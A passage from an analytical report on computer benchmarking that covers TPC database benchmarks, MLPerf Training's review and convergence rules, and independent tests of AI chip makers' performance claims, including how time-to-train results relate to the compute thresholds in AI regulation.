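TPC-C, with five kinds of transaction instead of one, lasted much longer but gradually became less useful in the same way. Raab reported in *TPC-C* in about 1998 that engineers had used up the easy improvements and were optimising their systems for the benchmark rather than for real operations. Clause 0.2, in the TPC-C rules since October 1993, could forbid a feature that existed only for the test, but not months spent tuning ordinary features to it.

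### Materialised views and TPC-D

TPC-D, which the council approved in 1994, tested a different kind of work. It consisted of 17 long, complicated questions put to a large database, like those a manager might ask about a company's sales. It ended in 1999 because of a feature that its rules did not prohibit.

A materialised view is a stored answer to a database query. If a company often asks for total sales by month, the database can calculate the totals once, keep them up to date, and look them up each time. IBM shipped the technology in its DB2 database in late 1998, and Enterprise Systems Journal's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) reported that it far surpassed earlier records, which IBM and Oracle had raised in small steps. Vendors knew the TPC-D benchmark's 17 questions in advance, so they could do most of the work before the timed test began.

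ITPro Today's *All's Fair?* judged that Oracle's use of materialised views followed the letter of the benchmark but defeated its purpose of measuring how well a database handles queries nobody has prepared for. The developer Serge Rielau recalled in a comment on Software Memories' *Historical significance of TPC benchmarks* (2009) that the race between Oracle and IBM made TPC-D obsolete within months. The TPC itself decided that TPC-D was "effectively broken", according to Nambiar and Poess in *The Making of TPC-DS*, and it lists the benchmark as obsolete from 6 April 1999.

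Any company that runs the same reports every week benefits from materialised views, so they were not a benchmark special, and Clause 0.2 was right to allow them. An audit could not have helped, because the vendors disclosed what they did and the rules allowed it. The problem was the test itself, as with matrix300 in SPEC's first suite.

The council replaced TPC-D with two benchmarks that used the same data. TPC-R let vendors use knowledge of the questions to prepare the database, which TPC-H forbids. Hardly anyone took an interest in TPC-R, and the council dropped it in January 2006. The council kept TPC-H, but that year Nambiar and Poess, who worked for Hewlett-Packard and Oracle, conceded that its questions were few and known beforehand, so engineers could still tune their software to them. TPC-H's successor, TPC-DS, has 99 questions.

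### Oracle's advertisement of 2009

On 27 August 2009 Oracle began advertising in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than IBM. The advertisement compared an official IBM score on TPC-C, a benchmark from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), with an Oracle result that it promised to announce on 14 October. Oracle had no TPC result at the time. The council ordered Oracle to stop the campaign and, a month after the first advertisement, announced a reprimand and a fine in *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation for Violations* (2009).

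Oracle's fine was $10,000, according to eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009). The previous fine, against Microsoft in 2005, was $5,000, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009). These sums are trivial for a company that can pay for a national advertising campaign, so any deterrent effect must have come from the bad publicity. The case was also unusually easy to decide, because the only question was whether Oracle had an official result.

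The policy covers only claims that rest on TPC benchmarks. When Oracle later advertised that its Exadata machines were "20x Faster" and had replaced IBM systems, IBM complained to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own watchdog. NAD recommended that Oracle drop the claims (*NAD Finds Oracle Took Necessary Action in Discontinuing Comparative Performance Claims*, 2012). Oracle agreed but said it would appeal.

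### Licences that forbid publishing tests

Customers could check vendors' scores, but many are not allowed to publish what they find. In the early 1980s David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested several commercial databases. Their results were controversial, and all the database vendors except IBM added licence terms, known in the industry as "DeWitt clauses", that ban users from publishing benchmarks. In 2008 DeWitt and Levine wrote that the major vendors other than IBM still required users to get permission before publishing benchmarks.

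Gray noticed as early as 1985 that customers who repeated a benchmark never reached the vendor's speed, and DeWitt and Levine found the same complaint more than twenty years later. Vendors may have used special versions of their products, or customers may lack the engineers to tune a system as thoroughly. A collection of published customer tests could help distinguish between these explanations, but the licences prevent one from forming.

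Vendors also control which official results are published. Shanley admitted to Computer Business Review that vendors don't publish bad results, and that nobody had found a way to make them do so. Tim Witham of the computer maker Sequent described getting close to publishing a result, only for the database company to refuse. The published scores are therefore a selection of the best results, even if each is accurate.

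### Costs and falling participation

Computer Business Review reported that a single publishable result could cost more than $1 million in the mid-1990s, and that Sequent spent about $6 million a year on benchmarking. The magazine called benchmarking increasingly expensive but gave no earlier figure. Much of the money went to engineers and equipment tied up for months, not to the audit. At Szárnyas's organisation, which modelled its process on the TPC's, an audit usually takes three or four months, partly because sponsors start without having read the specification properly.

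Participation in the TPC has declined, though the evidence is indirect. The TPC had 40 to 45 members for several years in the 1990s, 24 full members in 2009 and, by Szárnyas's count, about 21 this year. Vendors published about 300 TPC-A results. The designers of TPC-DS outlined it as early as 2002, but it came out in 2011 and had no audited result until 2018. *Analysis of Benchmark Development Times in the Transaction Processing Performance Council* (Poess, 2021) reports that new TPC benchmarks at first took about two years to write, but recent ones took about eight years.

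The pricing rules may also discourage vendors. They require three years of costs, including round-the-clock support with a four-hour response, and Szárnyas notes that they suit cloud services badly. Audited tests haven't ended public disputes either. After Databricks set an audited TPC-DS record in 2021, it and its rival Snowflake argued publicly over benchmarks.

Many vendors now use ClickBench, a free test that the database company ClickHouse designed and maintains. It covers more than 75 systems, and a fast one finishes in under 20 minutes. Anyone can submit a result, with few rules and no auditor. As in the 1980s, a vendor controls the test, but the code is now public, so anyone who doubts a result can rerun it in an afternoon.

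### Evidence for the rules

The TPC's most successful rules were those that left little to judgement. Requiring the database to grow with the claimed speed prevented the obvious trick of claiming high speeds on a small database, and requiring full disclosure stopped vendors from each running a private version of the same test. Even Richard Finkelstein, a consultant who told Computer Business Review that benchmarks had no predictive value, did not accuse vendors of returning to private versions. The fair-use rule worked against a company that advertised a score it didn't have because it, too, left little to judgement.

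The case for Clause 0.2 rests mainly on Oracle's withdrawal. DeWitt and Levine, who knew the industry well, wrote in 2008 that rumours of benchmark specials were still common despite the council's efforts. Rumours are weak evidence of cheating, but these show that fifteen years of compulsory audits hadn't restored trust. The case for audits is stronger on factual questions, such as whether the data survived a crash or a renamed query ran as fast as the original. An auditor of AI training compute would face both factual questions and questions of judgement.

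## MLPerf Training and its review rules

The main public benchmark for AI training is MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a stated model to a stated quality. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, runs it. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies test their own machines and submit the results. Before the results are published, the companies in each round inspect one another's code, and a program checks whether each model learned at a believable pace. MLCommons has no equivalent of the TPC's certified auditors.

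### Time to a stated quality

A system trains a model in steps. At each step it processes a batch of examples, called samples, and then adjusts the model's parameters. Dell, a server maker that takes part in MLPerf, explains in its *MLPerf Training introduction* that a tester can inflate the number of samples processed per second by using larger batches. Larger batches keep the chips busier, but the model usually needs more samples to learn the same amount.

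*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the suite, describes three problems peculiar to benchmarking training. Changes that let a system process data faster can increase the total time it needs to train a model to the target quality. Training also involves chance, so the same machine takes a different time on each run. And systems differ so much that it is hard to test them all fairly with identical code, or even identical settings.

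MLPerf therefore stops the clock when the model reaches a target on test data. In an older test, the model had to classify 75.9% of a set of images correctly. The target also limits what a company can gain from low precision. In June 2026, submitters used several 4-bit methods, according to MLCommons (2026), and all of them had to reach the required accuracy, whereas a chip maker can list a peak 4-bit speed on a datasheet without meeting any accuracy target.

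The targets are often far below the quality of a finished model, so finishing a test in a few minutes does not mean a company has trained a usable model in that time. MLCommons' *Contributing*, its guide for test writers, recommends a target just past the bend in the learning curve, where different runs finish after similar numbers of steps. It also says most tests should take about a week on one GPU. For the test based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives a target of 5.6 for log perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). A log perplexity of 5.6 is equivalent to choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens. The target for an earlier test, based on GPT-3, was 2.69, or about 15 tokens. AMD describes the test based on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as an early part of training, when the model learns quickly.

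### Preparing a submission

Each test starts from a reference implementation, public code that trains the model correctly but not necessarily fast. MLCommons requires the reference to use 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and the reference's developers must list every setting that submitters may change. They must also show that runs with different random starting points all reach the target.

Submitters can rewrite this code for their own hardware. In the closed division, they must keep the same model, data preparation, training method and target. The open division allows a different model or method, which makes its results less useful for comparing chips.

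Even in the closed division, a company with more engineers could win by finding better settings instead of building a better machine. MLPerf limits this by restricting which settings submitters can change. For Llama 3.1 8B, they can choose the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the length of a warm-up period. A slide in a talk by Mattson (2020) gives a similarly short list for earlier tests. During the review, companies can also borrow rivals' settings and rerun their own tests, so better settings don't remain an advantage for long.

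Most tests require ten runs, and the largest require three. Submitters discard the fastest and slowest and average the rest, so in a test with three runs only the middle one counts. MLCommons puts the remaining chance variation very roughly at 2.5% either way for image tests and 5% for others. A 3% difference between two systems on a language test is therefore too small for a buyer to rely on.

The submitter then hands over the code, the scripts that set up and start the test, the log of each run and a description of the system. Software from MLPerf checks the logs and the description for missing or forbidden entries. The description must state the number and model of the AI chips and the size of their memory, but the chips' clock rate is optional. Anyone calculating a system's peak performance from its MLPerf record may therefore have to find the clock rate elsewhere.

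### Reference convergence points

A faster chip processes samples more quickly, but it shouldn't change how many samples a model needs to reach the target. If a closed-division run needs far fewer samples than the reference code, the cause is probably something other than the chip. The submitter may have started from partly trained parameters, altered the training method or let the model see the test data. It could also have run the test thirty times and submitted the ten runs in which the model happened to learn fastest.

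MLCommons guards against this with reference convergence points, each of which is the average amount of data the reference code needs to reach the target at a particular batch size. The team that writes a test runs the reference at three or more batch sizes, doing at least twice as many runs at each size as a submitter must. In a 2021 talk, MLCommons' David Kanter listed these points among the suite's new standard methods.

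For Llama 3.1 8B with a batch size of 16, the reference needs 161,587 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 4,500. Suppose three companies each measure an average time of 100 minutes at that batch size:

| Average samples needed | What the checker does | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | Accepts the time unchanged | 100 minutes |
| 157,000 | Scales the time up to the reference | 100 × 161,587 / 157,000 = 102.9 minutes |
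| 120,000 | Rejects the result | None |

The company that needed 157,000 samples may have been lucky, so its time is corrected to what it would have been with average luck. The company that needed 170,000 gets no matching reduction. A run that needed 120,000 samples used 26% less data than the reference, a gap of more than nine standard deviations, which luck can't explain. The threshold for rejecting a result instead of correcting it depends on how much the reference runs vary. The checker must compare runs with the same settings, because better settings can legitimately let a model learn from less data.

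This check catches tricks that make a model learn from fewer samples, but not tricks that speed up the processing of each sample. If a chip maker's software contained a shortcut that sped up only the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 8B, the model would still need the usual number of samples, so the result would pass.

### Review by competitors

Under MLPerf's 2024 submission rules, the review takes about three weeks. After the submission deadline, all submitters can see each other's code and results, but the public cannot. Each company must review at least one other. The organisers rank submitters by number of results and pair neighbours on the list, so companies with many results usually review each other.

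By the end of the first week, a reviewer who finds a problem must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. In the second week, a committee of submitters and MLCommons officials considers the objections. If it upholds one, the submitter must fix the code, move the result to the open division or withdraw it. Submitters can withdraw a result for any reason until the middle of the third week, and MLCommons publishes everything at once in the fourth. The committee can waive a fault only if it changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't meaningfully affect the ranking.

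When the committee can't agree, each submitting organisation has one vote, even on objections to its own results. The stated reason is that competitors also sit on the committee, so the interests balance out. Officials without a submission in the round break ties, and if none of them can, a random number generator does.

MLPerf's reviewers can read the code that trains the model, so they see much more than SPEC's members did in the Intel case, when nothing in the published flags looked unusual. But a submitter can still use compiled software from a chip maker, as long as customers can get it and the submission gives its name and version. MLPerf's training rules forbid systems from detecting a benchmark and behaving differently as a result. Reviewers can enforce this in code they can read, but they can hardly do so in a compiled mathematics library, where an optimisation like the one in Intel's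 compiler could go unnoticed.

The voting may also be less balanced than the rules assume. According to NVIDIA (2026), 80% of the closed-division submissions in the latest round ran on its platforms, and they came from 20 partner organisations. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote, but independent partners each have their own. These partners compete to sell servers and cloud services, yet most benefit when NVIDIA's chips look fast. If someone objected to software that they all use, the partners on the committee would share an interest in rejecting the objection. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened, because the committee's discussions and votes are confidential and MLCommons eventually deletes the private copy of the submissions.

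The schedule also makes audit results due in the first week of the review. But these general rules don't specify who should audit a training result, and don't require an outside auditor to approve it.

### Rules on availability and advertising

MLPerf groups results by whether a customer could get the same system. To count as "available", a system must have a price and at least one outside customer who has already bought or rented it. Other customers must be able to buy or rent one within a reasonable time, which can be a few months for the largest systems. The software must be a supported release, or a test version whose improvements the maker promises to include in a supported release. This rules out compilers and libraries that a company builds for a benchmark and never sells.

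The "preview" category is for systems that are nearly ready. The submitter promises to enter the system as available in a later round, normally the next one, with equal or better performance. If it doesn't, MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. Experimental machines go into a third category, which requires no such promise. A company can therefore advertise a preview result for months before anyone knows whether customers will get that speed, but it loses the result if it drops the product.

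Anyone can run the tests and publish the times, but only members of MLCommons and its test partners can submit results for review. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require the label "unverified" on any score that hasn't gone through review. These rules are much more open than the database licences that forbid customers to publish tests.

A company that cites a result must identify the system, the version of the benchmark and the entry number. It may compare MLPerf results only with compatible MLPerf results, and must point out differences such as the number of chips. It may also publish a figure derived from a result, such as speed per chip, if it explains the basis and doesn't present the figure as official. MLCommons gives a company three business days to take down a claim that breaks the guidelines. It can also demand a correction, criticise the company publicly, bar it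 from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. The guidelines don't mention fines, but a ban would probably hurt a chip maker more than the $10,000 that Oracle paid the TPC.

### The two rounds of 2026

MLCommons published version 6.0 of MLPerf Training on 16 June 2026. Twenty-four organisations submitted 95 different systems, which used 13 kinds of AI chip in total. They included AMD, Google and NVIDIA, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Oracle. The round had more than twice as many cloud systems as the one six months before.

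It also added two tests based on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The smaller, GPT-OSS 20B, can run on a single server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA reported a fastest time of 2.02 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, on 8,192 of its GB300 GPUs.

Version 6.1 followed on 16 November 2026 with seven tests. A new test covers reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, and the test for recommendation systems uses a newer model than in version 6.0. This was the first round for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system, which trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes with 1,024 GPUs, compared with 8.03 minutes for the same number of GB300 GPUs. On the other six tests, NVIDIA reports a smaller advantage per GPU for Rubin, between 1.4 and 1.6 times.

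In NVIDIA's announcement, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) wrote that the company had the fastest time on all seven tests and that no other platform had results on all of them. Both claims are weaker than they sound. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 time came from 10,240 of the older GB300 GPUs, not from the new chip, so NVIDIA won that test through the size of its system. MLPerf also doesn't require companies to enter every test. Google (2026) published ten results, some on its own Ironwood chips and others on NVIDIA GPUs. When a chip maker skips a test, outsiders can't tell whether its chips would have done badly or its engineers were busy with something else.

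MLCommons also lets each submitter describe its own results in up to 300 words. It collects these statements in *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), where it notes that they don't reflect its own views. The review covers the times in the results table but not these statements.

### Corrections and disputes

MLCommons says on its results page that it sometimes modifies or invalidates published results, and it keeps a public log of the changes. Any member can object to a result after publication, but MLPerf treats the result as non-compliant only if fixing the fault would reduce performance by more than 5%, so smaller errors can remain. At least four MLPerf chairs screen each objection. If they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short report, which remains confidential.

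No dispute over an MLPerf Training result appears to have attracted nearly as much attention as SPEC's ruling on Intel's compiler. This may be because the review catches faults before publication. But public disputes would also be rare if the review worked badly, because submitters can withdraw a doubtful result before the public learns that it existed, and objections are secret. Few outsiders have a thousand GPUs with which to check a published time. The TPC's disputes became public partly because Oracle's rivals could argue about them in the trade press, whereas MLPerf's submitters can share only the general nature of the committee's decisions.

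Some official results are worse than what the machine can do. In version 1.1, Dell's official time for a speech-recognition test on a single server was 105.6 minutes. Dell later published an unverified time of 77.31 minutes, 27% lower, and explained that it had only had the resources to update a larger system's result before the deadline. Dell had an interest in reporting a faster time, but it also published the logs.

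### What a result is good evidence for

An MLPerf result is strong evidence that a particular system trained a particular model to the target quality in about the stated time. Rivals have read the code, and a program has compared the number of training samples it used with the reference. Customers can also repeat the test on smaller systems. AMD, for example, published a guide to reproducing its version 6.0 results with public code and ready-made software packages. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies could repeat a run on 8,192 GPUs, though.

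An MLPerf result is weaker evidence about tasks other than the one tested. Rubin's advantage over GB300 in version 6.1 ranged from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the test, so no single ratio describes how much faster the new chip is. A buyer whose model resembles none of the seven tested would have to guess whether its speedup would fall within that range, and where.

MLPerf results are an even weaker guide for customers who don't tune their software. The engineers who prepare submissions often work for the company that designed the chip, and they can rewrite the reference code to suit it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B test under its own rules. Its *Benchmark Overview* defines a baseline score for "out-of-the-box" performance, which allows code changes only if the code can't otherwise run on the machine. The gap between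 that score and a tuned one would show how much of the speed depends on expert work. Buyers who can't get both numbers should expect slower performance than the official result, which is what Gray's customers got with databases.

### Why minutes are not operations

A time-to-train result measures time, and an AI law with a compute threshold needs a number of operations. Multiplying the time by the number of GPUs doesn't close the gap, as three of NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-V3 show:

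| Round | Chip | Number of GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 6.0 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Version 6.1 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 137 |
| Version 6.1 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 71 |

The larger GB300 system finished in a quarter of the time the smaller one took but used twice as many GPU-hours. The chips spent some of the extra GPU-hours waiting for one another. Some probably also went to extra computation, because large systems tend to use large batches, which require more training samples. In MLCommons' reference data for Llama 3.1 405B, raising the batch size from 1,152 to 4,608 increases the number of samples needed by 56%. The software may also have improved between the rounds, which would account for part of the difference.

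Peak performance gives an upper limit on the computation used in the run. At Rubin's dense 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP/s, 1,024 GPUs could do at most 8.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 4.14 minutes, less than a thousandth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The actual total must be lower, but peak performance doesn't show by how much.

To calculate the total, an outsider needs the number of samples, the number of tokens in each and the number of operations per token. The test based on Meta's Llama 2 70B is a convenient example because AMD gives the length of its samples, 8,192 tokens. At a batch size of 8, the reference needs 3,187 samples, or about 26 million tokens. The test uses LoRA, a method that leaves the model's 70 billion parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. This takes roughly four operations per parameter for each token, against about six in ordinary training. The total is:

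26.1 million × 70 billion × 4 ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

At a batch size of 128, the reference needs 11,290 samples, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is three and a half times as much computation for the same quality. With enough chips, the larger batch can still finish sooner, so the faster of two results may have used more operations.

Using the wrong parameter count can also produce a misleading figure. For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation has to use the 37 billion parameters active for each token, because using all 671 billion would make the total 18 times too high. The measured time can also include work other than training. In the GPT-3 test, regular checks of the model's quality made up about 8% of the total work, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count those operations.

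MLPerf's published logs include the number of samples because its checker uses that number to judge how fast a model learned. Anyone can therefore estimate the operations behind a published result, and then the model FLOP utilisation. An AI developer may keep similar logs of its own training runs, but it doesn't have to show them to its competitors.

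## Outside tests of AI chip makers' claims

Outsiders who buy, rent or borrow AI chips can pick their own tasks and have no reason to favour the maker, unlike the companies that enter MLPerf. These outsiders nearly always measure lower performance than the datasheet peak. The shortfall varies so much between chips that a buyer who compares two datasheets can pick the slower chip.

### AMD's MI300X against NVIDIA's H100

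AMD launched the MI300X in late 2023 with a dense 16-bit peak of 1,307 teraFLOP/s, 32% above the H100's 989, and more than twice the memory. Its lead in AMD's own launch tests was smaller. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Performance* reports a lead of 10% to 20% in one test and notes that nearly all the tests covered inference (running a finished model), not training.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, then spent five months comparing the chips on training. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, timed matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They repeated each one 200 times after a warm-up, cleared the chip's cache between runs and took the median. They filled the matrices with random numbers distributed like those in a real model, because the values affect the speed.

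At 16-bit precision, the H100 reached about 720 teraFLOP/s, or 73% of its peak, and the MI300X reached about 620, or 47%. The MI300X was 14% slower even though its peak is 32% higher. At FP8, an 8-bit format, the H100 reached 65% of its peak and the MI300X 38%. The H100 ran on NVIDIA's standard public software, while the MI300X needed a special package that an AMD engineer had put together, which took about five hours to build.

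The team also trained four language models, or parts of them, on single servers. With AMD's public software, the H100 beat the MI300X in every test, at times by more than 2.5 times. Shortly before publication, AMD asked for a delay so that the article could include an unreleased development version of its software. With that version, the MI300X beat both the H100 and the H200 on the two Llama models but lost to the H100 on the other two. Patel and colleagues told readers to go by the public release, which was good advice for anyone buying in December 2024, but the development version is better evidence of what the chip itself could do.

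SemiAnalysis showed both companies drafts of the results and published its test code. It also acknowledged mistakes, including an incorrect count of operations per token in its first version, which forced the team to rerun everything. The test may have slightly favoured AMD, because it used larger batches on AMD's chips and ignored the extra training that large batches require. A rival benchmark had put the MI300X close to the H100, but according to SemiAnalysis, that benchmark left data in the cache and reported the fastest run instead of a typical one.

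AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of publication. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, report that she acknowledged many gaps in the software. AMD then added the MI300X to the automated tests for PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, and adopted SemiAnalysis's code for its own training benchmark.

SemiAnalysis had said it might repeat the training comparison, but its large comparisons since then have covered inference. *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the winner depended on the task. InferenceMAX, the firm's regularly repeated benchmark, also showed each company ahead on some models and at some response speeds. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, July 2026) described software fixes that made one large model respond up to 18 times faster on AMD hardware in under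 30 days. A test of a chip with immature software can therefore be out of date within a month.

### Training on three supercomputers

Academic researchers have made similar measurements on much larger machines. Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing AI*, trained language models on Perlmutter and Frontier, which belong to US national laboratories, and on Alps in Switzerland. They timed single matrix multiplications on the first two and took NVIDIA's own measurement for Alps. They then compared the speed of training with the advertised 16-bit peak. The training columns show a model with 40 billion parameters on 4,096 chips:

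| System | Chip | Advertised peak (teraFLOP/s) | Matrix multiplication | Training speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Training, share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 90% | 151 | 48.5% |
| Frontier | AMD MI250X (half) | 191.5 | 65% | 72 | 37.6% |
| Alps | NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 82% | 268 | 27.0% |

The H100's peak arithmetic speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but it trained the model only 1.8 times as fast. The network is a likely cause, because each H100 had the same network connection as each A100 and so could not exchange results with other chips any faster. The two tests also used different model code, which may explain part of the difference.

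Frontier reached 41% of peak speed on 512 half-chips but only 22% on 32,768. Two earlier teams had reached only about 30% of peak on the same machine at moderate scale, where Singh and colleagues got close to 40%, so such results depend partly on the software. Singh and colleagues were competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards fast scientific computing. The low shares are more convincing because the team had a strong incentive to push the speeds up.

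They also found that a default setting in PyTorch can slow computation. In a model with 320 billion parameters, one multiplication on Frontier ran at 6% of peak while others reached 55%, because PyTorch had picked a poorly optimised version of the operation. They had the program try three equivalent versions at the start of training and keep the fastest, which cut computation time per batch from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. The same fix gained only 2% to 4% on the other models.

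### Huawei's Ascend chips

Outsiders don't agree on the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend chips. *AscendFHE* (2026) gives the 16-bit peak of the Ascend 910B3 as 295 teraFLOP/s, derived from Huawei's software, while *AscSpMM* (2026) gives 313, 6% higher. The newer 910C joins two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 25 matrix cores per die and a peak of 379 teraFLOP/s, but Huawei's own paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), lists 24 cores. It also reports matrix multiplication at about 77% to 83% of peak, close to the share NVIDIA reports for the H100.

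*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 910C with the H100 on training. The researchers took 27 record-setting programs from a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. They moved the programs to eight 910Cs and required the model to reach the same quality at the same step. By their figures, the 910C's peak performance is 76% of the H100's, so on peak alone training should have taken about 1.3 times as long. It took 4.0 times as long on average, and 2.0 times as long after an AI coding agent had tuned the programs for up to 18 hours each. On four other training tasks, the 910C went from taking 2.8 times as long to 1.5 times as long after tuning.

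Much of the gap came from the compiler. On the fiftieth record, the H100 took 128 seconds with PyTorch's compiler and 338 without it. The compiler failed to produce a working program for the 910C, which took 563 seconds without it. That is 4.4 times the H100's time with the compiler and 1.7 times its time without it.

The contest also favours the H100, because entrants had been tuning their programs for that chip. On the second record, the tuned 910C took only 1.24 times as long as the H100, slightly better than its peak performance predicts, but by the fiftieth it took twice as long. Chen and colleagues were also promoting their tuning method, which looks better if the untuned code runs slowly. The tuned figures are therefore fairer, but even they probably understate how well the 910C runs code that nobody has optimised for NVIDIA.

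The comparison also depends on what counts as one chip. The 76% figure includes both of the 910C's dies. If the eight processors in the test had been single dies, their peak would have been 38% of the H100s', and taking twice as long as the H100s would have been faster than the datasheets predicted.

Speed figures don't show whether a chip's output is correct. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two large models on 16 Ascend 910 processors. Yu had to make twelve changes to the supplied software and switch off two features meant to increase speed, because they didn't work with one of the models. Another fault corrupted the model's output without any error message, and a benchmark that measured only speed would have missed it. The paper is one engineer's field report on inference, not a controlled test.

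### Sources of the gap

Immature software reduced performance the most in these tests, but it isn't always the main factor. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI computing platforms on inference and concluded that hardware mattered more than software. A Cerebras chip, which keeps a small model entirely in fast on-chip memory, took 23% as long per token as the H100. On the H100, switching off the best software optimisations made each token take up to 2.14 times as long, so default settings can halve a chip's speed even on the most mature platform.

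Memory and links between chips cause further losses. AMD advertises 448 gigabytes a second for the MI300X's links to other chips in the same server, almost the same as the H100's 450. Patel and colleagues explain that an MI300X reaches 448 only when it exchanges data with all seven others at once. Its link to any one of them runs at 64, whereas an H100 can send the full 450 to a single neighbour. According to *MindVL* (2025), Huawei's 910B chips also exchange data at 64 gigabytes a second, and they read memory more slowly than NVIDIA's chips.

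A chip's power limit can also make its real speeds differ where the datasheet lists them as equal. AMD's MI355X has the same listed peak for 6-bit and 4-bit numbers, but SemiAnalysis expected it to run at least 20% slower at 6 bits, because AI chips always reach their power limit.

A chip's own "utilisation" reading can also mislead testers, because its meaning can differ between chip makers. Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tool reports how busy the chip's processing blocks are, while Cerebras's tool reports arithmetic operations.

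### Google's comparison with El Capitan

Google announced its Ironwood chip in April 2025. DatacenterDynamics reported that a full system of 9,216 chips, at 4,614 teraFLOP/s each, would reach 42.5 exaFLOP/s. Google said this was more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which it put at 1.7 exaFLOP/s.

The multiplication is right, but the two numbers measure different things. Google's 42.5 is a theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers. El Capitan's 1.742 is a measured Linpack score for 64-bit numbers, as ITdaily's *How Google Lies About the Power of Its Latest Chips* pointed out. Timothy Prickett Morgan, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, put El Capitan's peak at 87.36 exaFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 43.68 for 16-bit ones. On equal terms:

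- Google's comparison: 42.5 / 1.742 = 24.4 in Ironwood's favour
- 8-bit peak against 8-bit peak: 87.36 / 42.5 = 2.05 in El Capitan's favour

The claimed ratio was therefore wrong by a factor of about 50. A factor of about 1.6 comes from comparing a peak with a measured score, since El Capitan's Linpack score is about 64% of its 64-bit peak. The remaining factor of 32 comes from the difference in precision.

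If 64-bit speed is irrelevant to AI, as the company could reasonably have said, then Google should have rated El Capitan at 8 bits too. R&D World called Google's comparison fundamentally misleading, and ITdaily found it hard to believe that Google hadn't meant to mislead.

Equal peaks don't show which machine would train a model faster. Frontier, an older AMD system, reached 22% of its peak at its largest scale, while Google reported about 45% for a run on some 50,000 of its earlier TPU v5e chips. If those shares applied here, both machines would deliver about 19 exaFLOP/s. This is a rough guess, because both shares come from older chips and neither is for 8-bit arithmetic.

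Independent researchers can also list peak figures that aren't comparable. Golden and colleagues' table gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100 and 197 for Google's TPU v5e, a tenfold difference. The H100 figure is its 8-bit peak, or its 16-bit peak with sparsity, while the TPU figure is a 16-bit peak without sparsity. When both are measured at 16-bit precision without sparsity, the H100's peak is about five times the TPU's.

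### The Chinese regulators' comparison

In September 2025 China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Beijing believed Chinese chips now performed about as well as the NVIDIA chips sold in China, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H20. The judgement did not cover the H100 or other chips that Washington had barred. Fortune (2025) wrote that Chinese processors might lag behind NVIDIA's best but still compare well with its restricted versions.

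Information about the method comes from news reports. According to Engadget, regulators called in chip makers including Huawei and Baidu and asked them to report how their products compared with NVIDIA's. ChannelNews' *Nvidia's Compliant Chip Blacklisted in Technology Sovereignty Push* adds that government agencies had surveyed technology companies about the gap, so the regulators may also have heard from users. State television showed Premier Li Qiang at a data centre where slides compared Chinese chips favourably with the H20. The test method, the scores and the list of chips compared do not appear to be public.

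The companies that reported could gain customers from a favourable answer, and the government wanted to reduce reliance on American chips. Even so, the conclusion was probably right about arithmetic speed. The H20's peak 16-bit speed is 148 teraFLOP/s, half the 910B's 295 and about a fifth of the 910C's. Even if the 910C trains at only half the speed of an H100, as in Chen and colleagues' tuned tests, it should still be much faster than an H20.

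The conclusion is much less certain for inference, where memory speed often limits performance. The H20 reads memory more than twice as fast as the 910B, and slightly faster than a 910C using both its dies. A regulator that compared only peak performance would have missed the H20's main strength. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, but he attributed the ban to the larger agendas of China and the United States and did not dispute the comparison.

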